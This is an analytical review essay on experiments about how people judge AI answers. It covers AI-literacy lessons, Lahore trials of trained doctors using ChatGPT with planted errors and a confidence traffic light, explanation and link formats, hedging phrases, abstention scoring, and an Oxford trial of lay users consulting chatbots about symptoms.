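Of these trials, only Puppart and Aru's measured acceptance of both right and wrong AI answers, and their estimate of sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, went down. The clearest change was in response bias, or how readily people accept answers in general, and the results for LLMimic look similar. One would expect this from lessons that are mostly facts, because learning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't teach a person which answers are wrong. A higher cut-off for accepting answers is useful against swindlers, but it isn't worth it for puzzles when half the answers are right, because people then reject more right answers too.

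The French workshop included the most practice in checking and produced the most promising results, but it was the longest lesson and had the least reliable comparison. It taught facts, checking and prompting together, so readers can't tell from its results which part helped. The increase in follow-up questions could come from practice with prompts, practice in judging answers, or two hours of adults encouraging pupils to question the AI.

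None of the trials tested whether practice in checking AI answers, with feedback on each one, helps on its own. It might, because Shaw and Nave's participants told right answers from wrong ones much better when they got both immediate feedback and a reward. A trial could separate the effect of feedback from that of the reward. One group could judge a set of right and wrong AI answers, learn after each one whether they had judged it correctly, and then be tested on new answers without feedback or a reward. A second group could spend the same time reading about how models work.

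Such a trial would need to observe behaviour, because self-ratings were a poor guide in all three trials that reported them. The Estonian students who felt better informed rejected more right answers. The French pupils' opinions of AI hardly changed, although their behaviour did, and their questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with how well they solved the problems. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), however, people who scored higher on chatbot literacy were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. But these people had not been taught, so the correlation has the same weaknesses as the surveys.

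### How long a lesson lasts

No published trial appears to have tested whether people still read AI answers better weeks or months after a lesson. The longest gap between lesson and test in these four trials was two days, after the French workshop. Both Clerc and colleagues and Fan and colleagues call for longer studies.

A short gap between lesson and test is a particular problem for lessons that work by making people wary. Someone who has just read about ChatGPT's mistakes has them fresh in mind, but may return to old habits after a month of mostly correct answers. Knowledge of specific faults can also go out of date. A student who learned in 2024 to look for objects with negative weights would probably find few in the answers of newer models.

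Xiao and colleagues trained 87 university educators to judge AI output, write prompts and build chatbots for their own work. They then analysed more than 17,000 messages to and from 214 of those chatbots over a year and a half, which shows that long records are possible. The records are better evidence of how the educators built and tested chatbots than of whether they would reject a wrong answer.

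The nearest evidence on whether such teaching has lasting effects comes from a study of misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Over four weeks, participants judged whether pieces of information were true, with and without a chatbot's help. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while the chatbot was helping. But their accuracy when judging new items alone later in the same session fell over the weeks, and they developed no lasting skill. A good course on checking AI answers might do better, because students would practise correcting the chatbot rather than being corrected by it.

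## Trials with doctors trained in AI literacy

The longest lesson in those four trials lasted two hours, and none of the learners were experts in the questions they had to answer. At Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the economist Ayesha Ali and their colleagues have run three randomised trials with doctors who had already trained in using AI. In the first, they gave doctors access to ChatGPT. In the second, they planted errors in its advice, and in the third, they put a warning light next to the advice.

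### Trained doctors with and without ChatGPT

The access trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, began in December 2024 with 60 licensed doctors. According to LUMS, all of them had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI mistakes. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The others could use anything except LLMs, and even their Google searches had to exclude AI summaries, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a site that republishes trial registrations.

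The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used ChatGPT scored every part. Of the 58 doctors who finished, those with ChatGPT averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

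ChatGPT working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. The scoring may explain some of this, because it rewards long and complete lists of findings, which an LLM produces easily. But the doctors could have copied those lists, so they seem to have left good advice unused, a form of under-reliance. Lay people who ask chatbots about symptoms also tend to do worse than the chatbot alone, according to *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by a co-author of one such trial.

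Doctors still beat the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who copied every answer would have raised her average score but lost her advantage in those cases. The score for ChatGPT alone also slightly overstates what it can do without a doctor, since someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings.

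### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers added errors to the AI's recommendations, whereas the only AI mistakes in the access trial were ChatGPT's own. In the summer of 2025 the researchers recruited 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could read or ignore GPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

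Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with partly flawed advice, compared with 90.5% with unaltered advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, doctors in the flawed group got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of 29 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the advice affected only those doctors, the drop among them was about 41 points. Doctors still got most of the diagnoses right in the cases with flawed advice.

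So doctors with the same amount of training used ChatGPT too little in one trial and relied on it too much in the other. Readers who are bad at telling good advice from bad will make both mistakes, and so will readers who are good at it but have no time to check.

### The missing untrained group

The abstract of the access trial concludes that its results underscore "the critical need for AI education". The results can't show that, because both groups of doctors had taken the same training. ChatGPT added 27.5 points for these trained doctors, but it might add just as much for untrained ones.

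The planted-error trial has the same gap. It shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped or harmed them. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, training halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 7, it did harm, perhaps by making doctors more comfortable with ChatGPT.

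To test the training itself, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to take the course now and others later, and give both groups the same mix of sound and flawed advice before the second group starts. If they also recorded which recommendations each doctor accepted, they could calculate sensitivity and response bias, which would show whether the course had made doctors better at telling sound advice from flawed advice or only less willing to accept any advice. The Lahore scores combine diagnosis, reasoning and next steps, so acceptance rates can't be calculated from them.

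The planted-error trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. Doctors who got such advice scored 73.3%, while doctors without ChatGPT in the access trial scored 42.6%. This gap doesn't show that the flawed advice helped unless the cases were equally hard and the doctors equally good in both trials.

### American doctors without training

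In an earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4 and didn't train them to use it. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, which were scored under almost the same scheme that the Lahore group later adopted. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

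A comparison of the trials seems to show that training raises the gain from 2 points to 27.5. Some researchers have begun to reason this way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for instance, contrasts the American result with recent work suggesting that LLMs may help more when doctors also get AI-literacy training.

The scores themselves point to another explanation:

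| Trial | With the LLM | Without it | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, no training (medians) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Lahore access trial, all trained (means) | 71.4% | 42.6% | about 83% |

The trained doctors in Lahore, Pakistan, did no better with ChatGPT than the untrained doctors in the United States. Nearly all of the difference between the two trials' results comes from the doctors who had no LLM, who scored 74% in the United States and 42.6% in Lahore. ChatGPT therefore had far more room to raise scores in Lahore, with or without training. The trials also used different models and time limits, and their doctors came from different health systems, any of which could account for part of the gap.

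The American result is also weak evidence against a benefit, because the true effect of GPT-4 could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Doctors who already used LLMs more than once a month seemed to gain 5 points and the rest nothing. That would fit the idea that practice helps, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

GPT-4 did help doctors in another trial at the same three American institutions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that, of 92 doctors who answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The two American trials used the same model and doctors from the same specialties, so whether an LLM helps can depend on the task. This is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between the Lahore and American results to training.

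Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could close the gap between doctors and the model by teaching doctors to write better prompts or by building ready-made prompts into their software. The Lahore trials provide weak evidence for ready-made prompts. Doctors who received finished, unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who had to question ChatGPT themselves scored 71.4%. But this comparison is also across trials, so it is no more reliable than the others.

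### A lecture for medical students

Medical students are easier to recruit than doctors, and a course can reach all of them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Those who started weakest gained the most.

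The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what effect the lecture had. Some students might have improved just by looking at the case a second time, and the weakest had the most room to improve. The 26 who got worse show that a lecture immediately beforehand doesn't protect everyone. The planted-error trial supports the same limited conclusion about 20 hours of training.

Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced them. Students whose accuracy fell and students whose accuracy rose both gave higher ratings than students whose accuracy hadn't changed. The researchers take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But a student whose ranking changed after talking to a chatbot was right to say that it had influenced her, whether the ranking got better or worse. To find out whether students could tell the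 difference, the researchers would have had to ask them which way the AI had changed their rankings.

### Wrong advice from any source

The planted-error trial shows that wrong advice misled doctors, but not that they followed it because it came from a machine. A doctor who reads a wrong recommendation in a textbook, or hears one from a senior colleague, may also get the diagnosis wrong. To show automation bias, the researchers would have needed a third group who received the same flawed recommendations under a colleague's name.

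The radiologists who followed made-up AI ratings don't settle whether doctors defer to AI in particular either, since nobody gave them the same ratings from a human. LLMs might still mislead doctors more than other sources of error do because they write so fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The cause of the mistakes matters for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to machines as such, they need lessons about machines, but if any confident wrong statement sways them, a course in checking sources and weighing evidence might help just as much, and they could also apply it to what colleagues tell them.

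Whichever explanation is right, general suspicion of AI would be a poor remedy. In the access trial, ChatGPT alone outscored the doctors who consulted it, so doctors who became suspicious of everything it wrote would have lost a large benefit to avoid a smaller harm. Doctors would do better to trust ChatGPT more where it is likely to be right and less where it isn't, but that is hard to teach in the abstract, because a doctor who knows that ChatGPT is right nine times out of ten still doesn't know whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

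### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore group next put that information on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this nudge with 72 trained doctors. Each doctor had six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors in both groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, below that, a traffic light with a numerical rating for the recommendation at hand.

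Three LLMs each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model, was rating advice attributed to ChatGPT.

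Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the light scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is better evidence for interface design than the other Lahore trials provide for teaching, because here the researchers randomly assigned the remedy itself. All the doctors had trained, so the light added something that their training had not. The trial doesn't show that the light works better than training, or that it would help untrained doctors. The doctors saw the test accuracy and the light together, so either could have caused the gain.

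The 7.6-point gain can't be compared with the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, because the group changed its scoring. The top diagnosis earned at most 2 points in the earlier scheme, but earns up to 18 in the new one, which the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026) reproduces. If each list of findings earns at most one point, the top diagnosis accounts for 18 of the 30 points available, and a gain of 7.6 percentage points amounts to about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases.

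The gain is also an average over equal numbers of cases with sound and flawed advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the light raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right, because some doctors rejected good advice when they saw an orange light. The average gain over the six cases would be 7.5 points. In a hospital where only one recommendation in ten was wrong, the same light would lower the average score by 2.5 points. Separate results for sound and flawed cases would show whether this is a real danger.

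### When the raters share the error

The light depends on the rating models detecting errors, and LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. This was more common when the models came from the same developer, and when they were individually more accurate. Using three of the best models as raters may therefore increase the chance that all three miss the same error.

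Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of LLMs that judge other systems' output. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches a standard formula: if every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. By that formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. The correlation for medical advice could be higher or lower.

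The next table applies the colour rules to some invented ratings, assuming that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%.

| Recommendation | Three ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and all raters agree | 97%, 94%, 97% | 96% | Orange |
| Wrong, and all raters notice | 30%, 20%, 40% | 30% | Red |
| Wrong, and one rater notices | 95%, 40%, 96% | 77% | Red |
| Wrong, and no rater notices | 96%, 94%, 98% | 96% | Orange |

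A strength of the design is that one dissenting model is enough to turn the light red. But when all three models share the error, the doctor sees the same thing she would see beside a correct recommendation. She may be worse off than without the light, because a rating of 96% looks like a second opinion. The strict rule for green helps a little, since an orange light is still a warning to stay alert. But if most recommendations are orange, she will probably stop noticing the warning.

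The light can still help despite shared errors. Suppose doctors accept 60% of wrong recommendations when there is no light, 30% when the light is red and 70% when it isn't. The light then reduces the number of errors they accept as long as the raters catch more than a quarter of them. If the raters catch 60%, doctors accept 46% of the errors instead of 60%, even though they accept more of the errors the raters miss.

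The Lahore trial probably made the raters' job easier than it would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made and had a fair chance of spotting them. A model is much more likely to approve wrong advice that it generated itself, and the other models may have learned the same mistake from similar text. A fairer test would use cases that ChatGPT had actually misdiagnosed and measure how often the light turned red.

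## Experiments that change the answer or the screen

The models behind the Lahore traffic light had to catch mistakes already in the advice. A developer can also act earlier by building a model that answers only when it is likely to be right.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", and a wrong answer scores no worse. If a right answer earns 1 point, a model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. In a 2025 preprint, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech checked ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and on the tenth, "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer that contained made-up details. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the tests influence which version people get.

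The researchers' remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let p be the model's chance of being right and L the penalty for an error, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points and should decline. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

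Exams have long used penalties like these, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses freely outscores a cautious one when the penalty is small but scores lower when it is large. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty size by guessing freely when there is no penalty for errors and declining to answer more often as the penalty rises.

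### How often models decline

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

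| Model | Right / wrong / declined | The same, with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

Three of the models rarely declined to answer, although two of them were wrong almost as often as they were right. The precaution removed 10 to 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 3 to 13 right ones. Most readers would accept that trade, but all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring, the precaution raised every model's score.

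The models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 and no precaution, all four scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. They were badly overconfident on these questions. The researchers used each model's default settings and chose a test that is hard for all of them, so the figures don't show how often the models err in ordinary use. Newer models may also be better calibrated.

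The errors that remain after the precaution are mostly ones the model repeats, so a reader who checks an answer by asking again will probably get the same wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues also admit that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so someone else has to choose that threshold without knowing how much a wrong answer would matter to them.

### What readers make of "I'm not sure"

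A model can also give its answer but say that it is unsure, and people clearly react to such phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a long list of opening phrases and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Reliance could differ widely even between near-synonyms, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 92% for "I'm quite sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

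It also matters whether an AI expresses doubt in the first person. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

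A chatbot has to base its hedging on its own confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers pick up on that confidence. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations favoured the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation in a confident, a fairly confident and an unsure version, and showed every participant a mixture. They then analysed only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulates a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one.

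Yet the participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew little about the subjects and gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Being told that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have no better answer and can only guess, as these participants had to. It is more useful to a parent who reads "I'm not sure about this dose" and can ring a pharmacist.

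Designers can also mark the uncertain parts of an answer, and how much text each mark covers seems to matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on single tokens agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on larger units. Confidence in the AI's answers was about the same either way. Perhaps when only a few words are marked, people assume the rest are correct.

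### Explanations and sources

Most chatbots now explain their answers, and many add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested the effects of explanations and links separately by showing 308 American adults answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers. Theta was right on half of them, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table adds d′, c and the overall share of correct final answers, calculated from the acceptance rates.

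| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that mislead most people. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Links made them better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Readers need that skill, and most of the lessons in the teaching trials failed to improve it.

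The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved in the same way, they would have answered 69% of questions correctly with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Links alone give the best results only when the AI is right on fewer than about 57% of questions. Explanations therefore do the most harm where the AI is weak, and readers often can't tell where it is weak.

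Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people left the links closed and about 20% when there were none. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so the links themselves may have helped less than this suggests. Even those who opened one were still wrong 63% of the time. The links were also unusually good. All of them led to real pages about the question, whereas AI search engines often cite pages that don't support their answers.

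Unopened links can reassure people too. When the AI was wrong, links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) tested search results instead of links and found that the results made people surer of their verdicts on true AI answers. People were least sure of their verdicts on answers with minor errors, so they may have sensed that something was off.

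### Why an explanation can sell a wrong answer

To produce Theta's explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced an argument for each. Explanations produced this way help people judge an answer only if the ones for wrong answers sound weaker.

People rated the justifications for Theta's wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. They seem to have taken the mere presence of reasons as a good sign, since 28 of them wrote that they had rejected answers that came without any. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. People said they would ask one for about 65% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation or links, but for only 28% of those shown with an explanation.

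Spotting a bad explanation takes close reading and usually some knowledge of the subject, though sometimes arithmetic is enough. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The difference suggests that the contradictions helped, but only three questions had them, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

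Training makes this worse because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers, and models trained on their ratings learn to explain everything. Steyvers and colleagues found that the extra length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Radiologists and three kinds of explanation

Experts have a better chance of catching a bad argument in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The advice included GPT-4's own mistakes, which makes this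 a more natural test than one with planted errors.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 19.2. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The next table shows how often radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis as their own. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

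| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% of cases | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% of cases | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% of cases | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. When it reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they were checking the steps, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was faulty.

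The step-by-step format still performed better after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the format made no significant difference. GPT-4 got only four cases wrong in the step-by-step format and five in the bare one, so a couple of unusual scans could change the result. The safest reading is that step-by-step reasoning made radiologists slightly more likely to accept right diagnoses but no more gullible, whereas explanations had made Theta's users more gullible.

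The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a radiologist doesn't consider a sixth. Razeghi's proposal that a chatbot set out several readings of a question could have the same problem, although giving sources for each reading may prevent it.

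### Chatty chatbots and small warnings

Developers can also change an answer's tone without changing its facts. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got back false information, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational version found it more credible.

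Liao and Sundar also varied what else was on the screen. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. To continue, a second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. A third group could click the button or skip it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could skip it clicked it.

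The optional button may have attracted people who already had doubts, though this can't explain the effect of the compulsory one. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false. A tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as good, and the experiment can't show whether chatty delivery also helps people accept true advice they would otherwise ignore. The check also did most of the judging for people, so it would be much less useful if it made mistakes, as the raters behind the traffic light could.

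Of these designs, the icon is the most like the notice under many chat windows that the AI can make mistakes. McVerry reports that the icon was not enough on its own. Readers can't tell from a general warning like this which answer to doubt. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiment worked better, but it described what to watch for, and people saw it just before a conversation in which the AI was trying to persuade them.

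### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing goes further than a warning by making people think before they can rely on the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In the best-known version, people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

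*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, had to wait for the advice, or had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, who may have needed the help least.

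The AI in that experiment was not a chatbot. Besides relying less on wrong advice, people also need to keep accepting good advice, and someone who has committed to a wrong answer may resist it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software whose suggestions made doctors more accurate if they saw them before forming a view, but hardly helped afterwards. Forcing doctors to answer first may therefore protect them from the software's errors but also lead them to reject much of its good advice.

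Suppose accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and the AI is right with probability r. If an intervention makes people accept right answers one percentage point less often, it must make them accept wrong answers r/(1 − r) points less often to break even. This is the same fraction as in the scoring rule. It comes to four points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 19 points for one that is right 95% of the time. A forced pause that helped with a mediocre model can therefore do more harm than good with an excellent one, unless errors are very harmful or the pause hardly affects how people treat right answers.

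### What users like and what helps them

Friction also slows people down. Theta's links added about 11 seconds per question when Theta's answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. That delay is reasonable for a question about medicines but irritating for one about football. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, too much disruption can tire people, make them worse at the task or reduce their trust in the AI.

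Users' preferences are a poor guide to which designs are worth using. When Theta was wrong, people rated its answers as easier to act on with links and an explanation (5.6 out of 7) than with links alone (4.6), but they rejected fewer of the answers that had both. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although they followed far more wrong diagnoses from the list. A well-meaning company that chose its design by asking users would add the explanation and drop the forced pause.

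A developer would also have commercial reasons to avoid these changes. A pause annoys customers immediately, but an error it would have prevented may never be noticed, or may be noticed in a hospital or courtroom where nobody blames the screen. A model that declines a third of hard questions looks worse than a rival that answers all of them, and answering each question twice as a precaution uses more computing power. But law firms and hospitals have good reason to pay for a model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues want to change the incentives for everyone by adding penalties for wrong answers to the tests that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention. The people who run the leaderboards would have to agree to this.

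A developer could also interrupt readers only when an answer seems doubtful. If a model's two attempts at a question disagreed, the developer could have the screen open a source for the reader or show a prompt to commit to her own answer first. She would lose little time on easy questions and have some reason to take the interruptions seriously. None of these experiments tested interruptions triggered by disagreement. This method would still miss errors that the model makes twice, and a reader who had learned to expect an interruption before every doubtful answer might trust those errors more.

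## Trials in which the model knows the answer and the user misses it

In most of the experiments on answers and screens, the researchers wrote the question, and people only had to judge the reply. Someone with a bad headache has to write the question herself, and she may leave out the most important detail. She then has to pick out what is useful in the reply. Trials of whole conversations can show how much information is lost at each step.

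### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill and decide what to do. They ran the trial between August and October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, as in real patients' lives.

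The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or no chatbot. The control group, which had no chatbot, could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). Each participant did up to two scenarios, which produced 600 answers per group. For each one, they chose a course of action and named every condition they considered relevant. An answer counted as right on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

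### From 95% to a third

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full scenario, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, compared with 65.7% in conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, whichever model they had used.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one in conversation | Users' final answers that contained one |
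|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, about 29 cases in every 100 went wrong because the right condition never came up in the conversation. In at least 31 more, it came up but the participant's answer left it out. Doctors in the Lahore access trial also scored lower than ChatGPT alone, but by a much smaller margin.

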